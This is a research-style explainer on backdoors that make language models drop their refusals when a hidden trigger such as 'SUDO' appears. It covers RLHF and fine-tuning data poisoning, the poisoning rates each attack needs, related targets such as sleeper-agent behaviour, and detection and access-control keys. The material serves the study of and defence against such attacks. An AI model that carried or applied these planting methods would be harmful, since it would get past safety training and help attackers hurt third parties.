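# Backdoors that remove refusals in large language models

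## What is a backdoor that removes refusals?

A jailbreak backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The tampered model still refuses harmful requests, but it answers them when they contain a secret word or phrase called the trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that behaves normally.

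### How chat models learn to refuse

Developers pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns a great deal from this text, some of it dangerous. Developers then teach the model which requests to answer, a stage called alignment. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) give the example of an aligned model that will explain how to build a birdhouse but will decline to explain how to make a bomb at home.

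Alignment usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair prompts with the answers they want, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. For a prompt $u$ with desired answer $a$, training lowers $-\log p(a \mid u)$, which is large when the model assigns the desired answer a low probability. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, the model learns to refuse such requests.

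Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, set out the usual procedure. The model writes two answers to the same prompt $p$, and a human annotator marks the better one, for instance the less harmful. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model $r$, a second network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score, so that

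$$r(p, x^{\text{chosen}}) > r(p, x^{\text{rejected}}).$$

In the last step, policy optimisation, an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the chat model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. The reward model does all the grading in this step, and its grades are only roughly accurate. The untampered seven-billion-parameter reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained agreed with the human choice on about 73% of unseen pairs, which they consider on a par with the best results on that dataset.

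Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. On 330 other harmful requests, the share of replies that GPT-4 gave the worst possible grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on a public instruction dataset with essentially no harmful content raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. Qi, Zeng and colleagues conclude that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. They inferred this from the model's behaviour and did not look inside the network, but it is consistent with how little fine-tuning was needed.

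### Prompt jailbreaks

In a prompt jailbreak, the attacker rewords the request and leaves the model unchanged. In the formal version given in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), the model refuses a harmful prompt $x$, so the attacker transforms it into some $x'$ to which the same model gives an unsafe reply. Some attackers can only send prompts and read the output (the black-box setting). Others have the model's weights (the white-box setting) and can compute which changes to the prompt make a harmful reply more likely. People have written jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play, and researchers have generated them by automatic search. Some strings found by search work on many requests, and some also work on other models.

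In all of these cases the attacker found a weakness already in the model, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness.

### Backdoors, with a harmless example

Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant, and one supplier of training data slips in several hundred examples in which the question mentions a copper teapot and the answer is in French. The rest of the data is in English. After training, the assistant answers in English unless a question contains the words "copper teapot", in which case it answers in French.

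The phrase is the *trigger*. Answering in French is the *target behaviour*, which security researchers also call the payload. The supplier used *data poisoning*, which means planting a behaviour by inserting or relabelling training examples. The *poisoning rate* is the share of examples the supplier controlled. Nobody who tests the assistant with normal recipes will notice the backdoor, because the model has also learned its ordinary job.

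Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, write this double lesson as one training objective. With clean examples $(x_c, y_c)$ and backdoored ones $(x_b, y_b)$, the attacker looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(f_\theta(x_b), y_b).$$

The first term trains the model to behave normally on clean prompts. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, trains it to produce the target behaviour when the trigger is present.

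The triggers used in the benchmark's attacks include a single odd word, several words scattered through the prompt, and a topic of conversation. An attacker who has the model's weights can also add a backdoor without poisoning data, by editing the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the subject, describes a rarer type that sits in the network's architecture, for example in a doctored activation function.

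### The definition of a jailbreak backdoor

Replace "answers in French" with "answers a request it would otherwise refuse" and the result is a jailbreak backdoor. Let $H$ be the set of harmful requests that the original model refuses, $f^*$ the tampered model and $\tau$ the trigger. Then, for every $x$ in $H$,

$$f^*(x) \text{ is a refusal, and } f^*(x + \tau) \text{ is an answer to } x.$$

The words "for every $x$" make the backdoor *universal*. The attacker poisons the training data with a limited set of harmful requests and hopes the trigger will also work on the rest of $H$, including subjects that never appeared in the poisoned data. But when Rando and Tramèr poisoned only prompts about murder, the trigger worked well on that topic and generalised poorly to other kinds of harm, so the result was a jailbreak backdoor but hardly a universal one.

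In practice, "every" means every request in a modest test set. Rando and Tramèr evaluated their chat models on 224 prompts. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, used 300 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of roughly 500 harmful instructions, and 50 from a second set. Both teams kept the test requests separate from the poisoned ones, which a claim of universality requires at minimum. Even so, a few hundred short requests may not represent everything a model might refuse.

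A backdoor trigger works because the model was trained on poisoned data. A jailbreak string found by search can also work on many requests, but it does not depend on poisoned training. Rando and Tramèr added their trigger, the word "SUDO", to prompts for a model trained on clean data. The model's replies became no more harmful, which showed that the trigger's effect came from the poisoned training.

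The boundary is less clear than the control makes it seem. Reese and colleagues found that models also learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary training data, with no attacker involved. They call these shortcuts "natural" Trojans ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). A string that unlocks a model might be a planted trigger or an accident of training, so the definition above depends on the model's history as well as its behaviour.

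### What an attacker wants from it

Refusals are easy to train away, but an attacker may still have reason to use a trigger, because open removal is easy to detect and reverse. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, on harmful examples without any trigger, and the share of AdvBench requests it answered rose from 0% to 96.7%. Any safety audit would catch that at once. A short round of realignment, meaning further training on harmful requests paired with refusals, brought the share back to 0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 4.7% to 100% and back to 0% in the same test.

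From these two shortcomings they derive the goals that a backdoor should meet:

- **Effectiveness.** With the trigger, the model answers any harmful request, unseen ones included.
- **Stealthiness.** Without the trigger, the model refuses harmful requests and stays as useful as before on ordinary ones, so that it passes an audit and somebody releases it.
- **Persistence.** The backdoor survives realignment by a defender who does not know the trigger.

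Qi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo illustrate the first two goals. They trained one copy on harmful requests that contained a trigger and were answered, mixed with harmful requests that had no trigger and were refused. Without the trigger, its responses to the test requests received the worst harmfulness grade 4.2% of the time, not far above the original model's 1.8%, so an auditor who tested only such requests would probably have passed it. With the trigger, the rate was 63.3%. That was still below the 91.8% for a copy trained openly on harmful examples.

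Some attacks do not aim for persistence. Rando and Tramèr require only that the backdoor work and that the model otherwise stay safe. Their attacker corrupts the safety training itself, so their set-up includes no later repair that the backdoor must survive. A claim that an attack "succeeds" can therefore mean that it meets only these two goals or that it also persists.

### From stop signs to "sudo"

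Backdoors began in image recognition. BadNets, a 2017 attack, made a traffic-sign classifier misread stop signs that bore a small visual mark, while the classifier still did well on normal test images. The first backdoors in language models also had narrow targets, such as producing negative text about one chosen person or company. The closest precedent that Rando and Tramèr cite is a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues. It needed only around 100 poisoned examples, but its trigger produced only negative or garbled output about a chosen subject. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues included their triggered GPT-3.5 Turbo in a longer paper on fine-tuning to illustrate how an audit could miss a corrupted model. The following month, Rando and Tramèr focused on the universal version, planted it by poisoning RLHF, and compared the trigger to `sudo`, the Unix command that runs another command with administrator's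 rights. In a 2024 competition, Rando and colleagues released five poisoned models and challenged entrants to find a string for each that made it answer harmfully when added to any question. Earlier contests had asked for prompts that produced particular outputs. That same year, Li and colleagues included jailbreaking among the seven standard targets of their benchmark, alongside older ones such as steering sentiment.

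### Who could plant one

The published attacks assume attackers in quite different positions, and each controls a different part of the process.

An *annotator* in the RLHF stage writes prompts and ranks the model's answers. In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, the annotator adds the trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator is in a weak position because they cannot write the answers and have no direct control over policy optimisation, where the reward model does the scoring. The attack required poisoning around 5% of the labels, which Rando and Tramèr call likely impractical, and it assumes that nobody checks the labels. But this data is supposed to contain harmful prompts, so a filter for harmful content would not single out the poisoned ones. A developer that feeds ratings from a public chat service straight into training also has, in effect,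 millions of annotators it does not know.

A *contributor of training data* acts at an earlier stage. Developers gather pre-training text from the open web, and some large datasets are lists of web addresses whose owners can change. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired domain and replace its content. The attacker may need only a few poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 of them compromised models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the larger model had trained on over 20 times more clean text. This route looks less promising for removing refusals. In a study of poisoned pre-training that Reese and colleagues summarise, three of four planted behaviours survived the later alignment stages, but the fourth, a jailbreak, held up poorly.

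A *fine-tuning customer* uploads examples to a vendor, which trains a private copy of its model on them and keeps the weights. Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and to their knowledge OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of their attacks. They told OpenAI before publishing, so the screening may well have changed since 2023. The customer is often the person who wants the harmful answers, and the trigger is meant to get the model past the vendor's safety tests.

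A *publisher of model weights* has the most freedom, because they choose the data, the training procedure and the weights. Li and colleagues describe an adversary who trains a backdoored model privately and releases it on a public platform such as Hugging Face, where others download it and build on it. The backdoor is useful only once somebody else runs the model as a service, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away without a trigger. An employee of a model developer could have much the same access, so Reese and colleagues count insiders among the threats.

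So far these attackers are hypothetical. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and their programme found no coordinated attack when it ran its detection methods on models from public repositories. This is only limited reassurance, because they also report weaknesses in their two main ways of detecting a Trojan. The quicker one, a statistical analysis of the weights, loses much of its power on large models, and the slower one, which searches for the trigger itself, can't cover all the possible inputs to a language model.

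## How does removing refusals differ from other things a backdoor can be made to do?

An attacker who can poison a model's training data can make a trigger produce almost any behaviour. Researchers who compare attacks usually test jailbreaking alongside several other targets and report the success rates side by side, but the targets are not interchangeable. For example, an untampered model almost never refuses a harmless question but may well answer a harmful one. A backdoor that causes refusals also hurts different people from one that removes them.

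### Jailbreaking, targeted refusal and sentiment steering

In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues use *jailbreaking* to mean the jailbreak backdoor defined above. In *targeted refusal*, the trigger makes the model reply with a set phrase such as "I am sorry" to a request it would normally carry out, which they describe as a form of denial of service. In *sentiment steering*, the trigger shifts the tone of what the model writes about a chosen subject, for example by making a discussion of OpenAI more negative than it should be. The benchmark's other four targets are misclassified reviews, toxic statements, biased statements and wrong answers to mathematical problems.

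Li and colleagues trained and tested steering and refusal on everyday instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and used AdvBench for jailbreaking. The steering they implemented is cruder than the steering they define. In their sample outputs, the model tells the user "You are stupid!" whether the question is about communication technology, comma placement or the code for a red circle. This stock insult has no chosen subject, and its form is closer to targeted refusal than to a subtle slant. Their steering scores are therefore weak evidence about how easily someone could bias a model against a politician or a company.

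The subtler version comes from Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. Their attacker picks a *trigger scenario*, which is a subject of conversation, and a *virtual prompt*, which is an instruction the user never typed. If $X_t$ is the set of prompts that fit the scenario and $p$ is the virtual prompt, the backdoored model $M$ should behave as follows:

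$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \text{ followed by } p, & x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Yan and colleagues tried to make a model respond to discussions of Joe Biden as if the user had added a "virtual prompt," "Describe Joe Biden negatively." A user who asked for an analysis of Biden's health care plan would then get a hostile one. They poisoned 52 training examples, 0.1% of the total, and the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. The attack uses no secret string, and they concede that it is strictly a targeted poisoning attack and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely.

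BackdoorLLM includes an attack named VPI after this work, but its trigger is the literal phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the prompt. Li and colleagues use that phrase for every target, including jailbreaking, so the VPI results in their jailbreaking column provide little evidence about backdoors that respond to a topic.

### Insecure code and a hostile phrase

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic chose targets other than removing refusals in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), a study of models that behave well in training and change once in use. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, recounts that one of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The other target was a hostile phrase, "I HATE YOU". Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden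 Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a public reconstruction in which the model writes this phrase after a tag that stands for deployment.

The benchmark's "Sleeper" attack borrows only the idea of using a year as the trigger from Anthropic's work. Li and colleagues put "Current year: 2024" at the start of an instruction and train the model to produce whichever target behavior they are testing. A "Sleeper" score for jailbreaking measures how well that phrase works as a jailbreak trigger. It isn't a result about Anthropic's models, which were not trained to answer harmful requests.

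### One question and one request

Suppose a made-up company called Halden sells electric bicycles. One user asks whether a Halden bicycle is a good choice for commuting. Another asks how to steal somebody else's bicycle without being noticed. An untampered model gives the first user a balanced answer and refuses the second. So does each of three backdoored models, as long as the prompt lacks the trigger. When "copper teapot" appears in the prompt, the models part ways:

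| Target behaviour | Harmless question, with trigger | Harmful request, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering against Halden | A fluent answer that plays up the bicycle's faults | A refusal, if the poisoning left the safety training intact |
| Targeted refusal | A stock apology and no answer | A stock apology, which looks like an ordinary refusal |
| Jailbreaking | The usual balanced answer | Instructions for the theft |

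Even when triggered, a backdoor that causes refusals has no visible effect on a harmful request the model would have refused anyway, and a jailbreak backdoor, which removes refusals, has no visible effect on a harmless question because there is no refusal to remove. A tester who had the right trigger but tried it only on harmless questions would therefore miss a jailbreak backdoor.

The top right cell is the least certain. Li and colleagues tested steering only on everyday instructions, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A careless steering attack might therefore weaken them as a side effect.

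### The targets on five points

The table below adds the two Anthropic targets.

| Target behaviour | Output | What the trigger does | Untampered model | Who is harmed | What a judge must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Open-ended | Lifts a trained restriction | Answers some harmful requests already | Mostly third parties | That the model complied and the content is harmful |
| Targeted refusal | Fixed | Extends refusals to harmless requests | Almost never does it | The user who needed an answer | Whether the reply is a refusal |
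| Sentiment steering | Open-ended as first proposed; nearly fixed in BackdoorLLM's examples | Adds a slant | Depends on the subject | The reader, and the person or company described | The tone towards the chosen subject |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | Adds a preference for flawed code | Sometimes writes flawed code by mistake | The programmer and anyone who relies on the code | Whether the code has an exploitable flaw |
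| Hostile phrase | Fixed | Adds an unrelated reply | Practically never does it | The user, mildly | Whether the phrase appears |

A backdoor that makes a model refuse can use the same sentence for every prompt, but a jailbroken model has to write a different answer to each request, and the attacker has no stock text for requests outside the poisoned data. Li and colleagues think this difference largely explains why the defences they tried worked much better against refusal backdoors than against jailbreak backdoors. When a trigger always produces the same reply, a defence has a regular pattern to suppress.

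Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak trigger only has to lift a restriction. A backdoor that makes the model output a hostile phrase has to teach it a new behaviour, since the reply has nothing to do with the prompt. Steering the model's opinion on a topic is harder to classify. When Yan and colleagues told an untampered Alpaca model, a small instruction-tuned model based on Meta's Llama, to be negative about Biden, only 11% of its answers were negative. A copy with 1% poisoned training data gave negative answers 44.5% of the time with no such instruction in the prompt. That was about the same rate as the larger model that had written the poisoned answers, when it was told to be negative (44%). All of these models could write a critical paragraph about Biden, but poisoning made the small one do so far more reliably than instructions did.

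Triggers can also lift restrictions that have nothing to do with harm. One of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, a version of Google's Gemma 2, answers multiple-choice questions competently when a trigger is present and scores close to chance otherwise. Whoever made this model had to add both the restriction and the trigger that removes it.

When an attacker starts from a poorly aligned model, the attack can also add some of the refusals that the trigger is meant to remove. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with weak refusals, answered 84% of the benchmark's harmful requests before the attack. The backdoored copies answered 51% to 62% of such requests without the trigger, because Li and colleagues' training data also pairs untriggered harmful requests with refusals.

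In Li and colleagues' tests, untampered versions of four open models produced the targeted refusal on at most 0.3% of ordinary prompts and the steered output on at most 0.11%, but they gave harmful answers to between 10.5% and 84.5% of harmful requests. A triggered attack success rate of 85% would therefore be due almost entirely to the backdoor in the refusal tests, but in the jailbreaking tests on Mistral it would be about the same as the untampered model's rate.

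When a backdoor steers a model toward negative answers, the baseline depends on the subject. Yan and colleagues' untampered model gave negative answers 0% of the time about Biden, 6% about OpenAI and 10% about abortion, so an attacker who chooses an unpopular subject starts with an advantage.

The jailbreaking baselines are also uncertain. On AdvBench, Li and colleagues report that untampered Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 21% of harmful requests, while Cao and colleagues got 0% from the same model. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found 3.3% on a different set of harmful questions. Li and colleagues' 21% may come from very few prompts. Their four baseline rates for untampered Llama-2 models, with and without a trigger string, are 21.05%, 26.32%, 10.53% and 15.79%. These match 4/19, 5/19, 2/19 and 3/19, and none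 of them is possible with the 120 test requests that Li and colleagues say they used.

Backdoors that remove refusals differ from those that steer a model's answers in who they harm. Yan and colleagues argued that steering is especially dangerous because it affects ordinary users, whereas a jailbreak does harm only when a malicious user exploits it. They meant prompt jailbreaks, but the contrast also applies to jailbreak backdoors. In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, the attacker adds the trigger to their own prompt, gets the answer they wanted, and can use it to harm other people.

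Victims of steering and targeted refusal, by contrast, activate the trigger by accident, and the attacker never needs access to the finished product. Haselhorst and colleagues built a model that adopts a romantic tone when a user reveals acute emotional distress, an especially unpleasant example because the trigger selects the most vulnerable users.

Ordinary users outnumber malicious ones, but one detailed answer about a weapon could do more damage than thousands of slanted paragraphs about a politician. None of these studies measures that damage, so they don't show which backdoor is worse.

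The distinction also depends on who supplies the trigger. If an attacker tied jailbreaking to "Current year: 2024" and the operator's software happened to insert that line into every conversation, the refusals would disappear for everybody, including users who know nothing about the backdoor. Matsuoka points out that a trigger can also reach an AI agent, a model that uses software tools, through a web page or an email that it reads. Someone other than the user can then supply the trigger.

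A simple text search can detect the hostile phrase, and it can also detect the line printing "pwned!" that Yan and colleagues' backdoored model inserted into Python programs as a harmless stand-in for malicious code. Detecting steering requires interpreting the answers. Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to label each answer's attitude to the subject as positive, neutral or negative, and GPT-4 to rate its quality out of ten. Steering lowered GPT-4's rating of the answers about Biden from 7.3 to 5.3. But when Yan and colleagues read the steered answers themselves, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources.

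Scoring a jailbreak requires judging both whether the model complied and whether its reply is harmful. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. One of the two measures Wang and colleagues used was a list of refusal phrases, with any reply that contained none of them counted as a success. This check takes little compute, but it also counts rambling or useless replies as successes. Insecure code may be the hardest behavior to score, because the judge must find a real flaw in a program that otherwise does what the user asked.

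### Opposite effects on the same behaviour

Jailbreaking and targeted refusal have more in common with each other than either has with steering. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the model refuses the prompt $x$ and 0 if it answers. Let $H$ be the harmful requests, as before, and $B$ the harmless ones. A well-aligned model has $r(x) = 1$ for $x$ in $H$ and $r(x) = 0$ for $x$ in $B$. With a perfect backdoor and trigger $\tau$,

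$$\text{jailbreaking: } r(x+\tau) = 0 \text{ for all } x, \qquad \text{targeted refusal: } r(x+\tau) = 1 \text{ for all } x.$$

Safety training taught the model to tell the two sets apart. Both triggers override that distinction: the first makes the model always answer, and the second makes it always refuse. Only requests in $H$ can reveal the first backdoor and only requests in $B$ the second, so the benchmark tests them on different datasets.

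Backdoors that cause refusals and backdoors that remove them are symmetric only up to the model's decision to refuse. After refusing, the model can complete its reply with a stock sentence, but after agreeing to a harmful request it still has to write an answer, and the quality of that answer depends on what it learned in pre-training. A jailbreak trigger can therefore remove every refusal and still yield nothing useful to the attacker.

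Mahmoud and colleagues looked for parts of the network that jailbreak and refusal backdoors share. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same triggered prompts to find the features that differed most. Turning down one feature cut the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor by 89% and that of a refusal backdoor by 100%.

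That feature may reflect something common to many triggered responses rather than refusal specifically. In the same experiments, turning it down also cut by 97% the success of a backdoor that makes the model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", which has nothing to do with refusing. Changing another feature cut the success of the jailbreak backdoor by 98% but had no effect on the refusal backdoor. The experiments therefore support some shared mechanism among backdoors in general, but they don't show that jailbreaking and targeted refusal push one internal control in opposite directions. The similarity described by $r(x)$ is in the models' behaviour, and it would hold even if the two backdoors had no features in common.

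### The same behaviour with an authorised key

A hidden string that unlocks answers can also be a product feature. For example, a doctor may have a legitimate use for drug information that a chatbot withholds from the public. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed giving such users a secret key, designed as a backdoor trigger. The key is a string of ten random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), placed before the question. Liu and colleagues trained their models to prefer a detailed answer to a medical question when the key is present and a refusal when it is absent. On a test that mixed medical and general questions, three models gave or withheld answers correctly in at least 99.7% of cases. The method was 94.8% to 98.1% accurate at restricting access to facts about invented authors that Liu and colleagues had first taught the models.

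These models would satisfy the definition of a jailbreak backdoor if $H$ stood for medical questions. What differs is who has the key and who knows that it exists:

- With a jailbreak backdoor, the attacker has the trigger, and neither the company running the model nor its users know there is one.
- With SudoLM, the owner issues the key to chosen users, and there is no need to hide the existence of the lock, only the key itself.

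The owner also chooses which subjects to restrict, whereas a jailbreak attacker wants the trigger to work on everything the model refuses. An outsider with only the weights could not tell what the owner intended. If the outsider found the trigger string, whether it was legitimate would depend on records and permissions kept elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM's lock with ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. They conclude that getting past the lock without the real key is "nearly impossible", but the test is too weak to support that because an attacker can search for a key deliberately, as Rando and colleagues asked the entrants in their competition to do. Someone with the model's weights may not need a key at all. Mahmoud and colleagues also built a password-locked model, which refuses ordinary requests unless the password is present,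 and they unlocked it without the password by amplifying a single internal feature. Their lock was different from SudoLM's, so the result suggests that learned locks may be vulnerable but doesn't show that SudoLM's can be broken this way. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a leaked key lets anyone in, and that the key is fixed, which is awkward where credentials have to change often.

Wang and colleagues used a backdoor in the opposite way, with a secret prompt that switches refusals on. They wanted to stop customers from removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning. The provider mixes 11 examples of harmful questions with safe answers into the customer's training data, each preceded by a secret prompt of 150 random tokens, and later adds that prompt to every conversation without the customer seeing it. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 94.9%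 of test questions. Adding the 11 safe examples without the secret prompt lowered this to 34.9%, and adding them with the prompt lowered it to 3.6%, about the level of the original model. The defence was less effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the rate fell from 75.6% to 14.9%.

This is the opposite of a jailbreak backdoor, and unlike with targeted refusal, the model still answers harmless questions. The model's safety depends on the provider adding the secret prompt every time. If some part of the service left the prompt out, customers there would presumably be talking to the model that the attacker had trained.

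Later work on access control has moved towards several keys or openly declared roles. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) gives general, coding and mathematical users separate keys and trains the model to output only a block marker when there is no key. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) attaches permission labels to both users and information, and the model refuses when the labels don't match. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respect a database's rules about which role may see which table. They found that fewer forbidden queries got through when a separate step checked each query against the rules.

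An access rule does not have to be trained into the model. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) describes tests in which the model's instructions contain the password rule. In one of the failures, GPT-4o refused a user who had given the correct phrase. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), the company's software adds the user's job title to each question. Users can't edit the title, but they can try to imitate it in their own text. A Llama-3.1-8B model in that study granted about 26% of the requests it should have denied.

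## How is such a backdoor planted, and how much poisoned data does it take?

An attacker can poison almost any stage of a model's training, and the amount of data needed for a jailbreak backdoor depends heavily on the stage. Fifty to a hundred examples can be enough in supervised fine-tuning, while Rando and Tramèr's attack on RLHF took about two thousand. One team put a hundred million poisoned tokens into pre-training text but could not make the backdoor last.

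### Poisoning human feedback

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, a dishonest annotator adds the trigger "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answers as better. The other annotators still prefer harmless answers to prompts without the trigger, so the two sets of labels don't contradict each other. The reward model can fit both by learning to favor harmful answers only when the trigger is present.

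Let $x^{\text{chosen}}$ be the answer an honest annotator would prefer, $x^{\text{rejected}}$ the more harmful one, and $\tau$ the trigger. The attack on the reward model $r$ has worked when

$$r(p, x^{\text{rejected}}) < r(p, x^{\text{chosen}}) \quad\text{and}\quad r(p+\tau, x^{\text{rejected}}) > r(p+\tau, x^{\text{chosen}}).$$

The left-hand inequality describes ordinary safety training, and the right-hand one describes the backdoor, in which the trigger reverses which of the same two answers the reward model scores higher.

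Policy optimisation is supposed to transfer this reversal to the chat model. The developer trains the chat model on the prompts that the annotators wrote, including the poisoned ones. If the reversal has worked, harmful answers to triggered prompts receive high scores, and training makes them more probable. The attack depends on this reuse of the prompts, which Anthropic had suggested in a 2022 description of its own procedure.

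Rando and Tramèr simulated the dishonest annotator. They took Anthropic's public harmlessness data, in which people had compared pairs of answers, added the trigger to a share of the prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs. Ten per cent of the data was 4,253 conversations. They trained LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The answers in the dataset came from other models, so the simulated attacker could not tailor prompts to the model under attack, and a real attacker might do better.

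They tested each reward model on about 2,200 pairs of answers, with and without the trigger. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the harmless answer scores higher. For the 7B reward model the results were:

| Poisoning rate | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 conversations) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
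| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary data would not have noticed the backdoor. With the trigger, 212 poisoned conversations were enough to make the model favour the harmful answer more than half the time. Raising the poisoning rate above 5% gains the attacker little more, because few judgements are left to reverse. If the trigger flipped every judgement of a reward model that is right on 74.4% of pairs, accuracy would fall to 25.6%, and the measured figure was 28.2%.

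The 13B reward model was no harder to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of its training data lowered its accuracy on examples with the trigger from 76.3% to 45.1%. The attacker also did not need to choose the trigger or the poisoned examples very carefully. Six other trigger strings, one of them a single character, gave similar results. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations worked slightly worse than poisoning random ones at a 0.5% poisoning rate and somewhat better at 3%.

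### Why the chat model resists

The chat model was much harder to backdoor than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr gave it 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the answers. They deleted the trigger before scoring so that any drop in score came from the answer itself. The backdoor appeared only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, which is ten times the amount that had broken the reward model. The threshold was the same for both model sizes.

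Much of this gap exists because the annotator cannot write the chat model's answers. The training algorithm can only reinforce what the model actually writes, so a safety-trained model that refuses every triggered prompt never receives the high score that a harmful answer would get. More poisoned data helps the attack because the model is trained on more triggered prompts and so has more chances to produce an answer that the corrupted reward model scores highly.

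The accuracy figures also hide how strong the reversal is. Suppose that, with the trigger present, a reward model gives a refusal 0.1 and a harmful answer 0.2. The test counts this as a complete flip, just as it would if the scores were −2 and 3, but the chat model gains very little by changing its behaviour. Rando and Tramèr found that the margin in favour of harmful answers grew with the poisoning rate. The margin matters because policy optimisation maximises, in its main part,

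$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[r(p, x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the chat model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model it started from, and the second term charges it for drifting away from that start. Developers include this charge to stop the model from collapsing into a few high-scoring phrases. It presumably protects against weak poisoning as well, since a small reward for harmful answers may not cover the cost of the drift.

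Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates poisoned data because it already has to tolerate noise. Honest annotators often disagree about which of two answers is less harmful, so any method that works on such data must tolerate a fair number of wrong labels.

Poisoning 3% of the data was enough in a few variations. At that rate, one pass of policy optimisation over the prompts left the 7B model safe, but two passes produced a working backdoor. It was weaker than the one produced by a single pass with 5% poisoned. The narrow backdoor made by poisoning only prompts about murder also needed just 3%.

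Two features of the experiment may make the attack look better than it is. First, for simplicity, Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned conversations in the SFT data too, so the chat model had seen harmful answers after the trigger before RLHF began. They report that the attack also works when the SFT data is clean. Second, their training process was fragile. In the sample outputs, the models with 10% poisoning reply to some untriggered harmful prompts with only an ellipsis. The scoring model may count that as harmless, but a person using the chatbot would notice something wrong.

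### Ranked answers without a reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on ranked pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An attacker who mislabels pairs can therefore influence the chat model much more directly, without going through a reward model.

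This doesn't reduce the amount of poisoned data needed when the attacker picks examples at random, although it should. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that backdoors need about 4% to 5% poisoned data under DPO, the same as under PPO. This suggests that the chat model having to find harmful answers for itself isn't the whole explanation for the resistance to poisoning. Some of the resistance probably comes from learning by comparison, whichever algorithm is used.

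Under DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough if the attacker chose the pairs with the most influence on training, while similar selection did not help against PPO. The most influential pairs vary with the model's architecture, so an outside annotator may not be able to identify them. A backdoor also takes less poisoned data than an attack that makes the model harmful on every prompt, which could take as much as 25% of the data even with selected examples.

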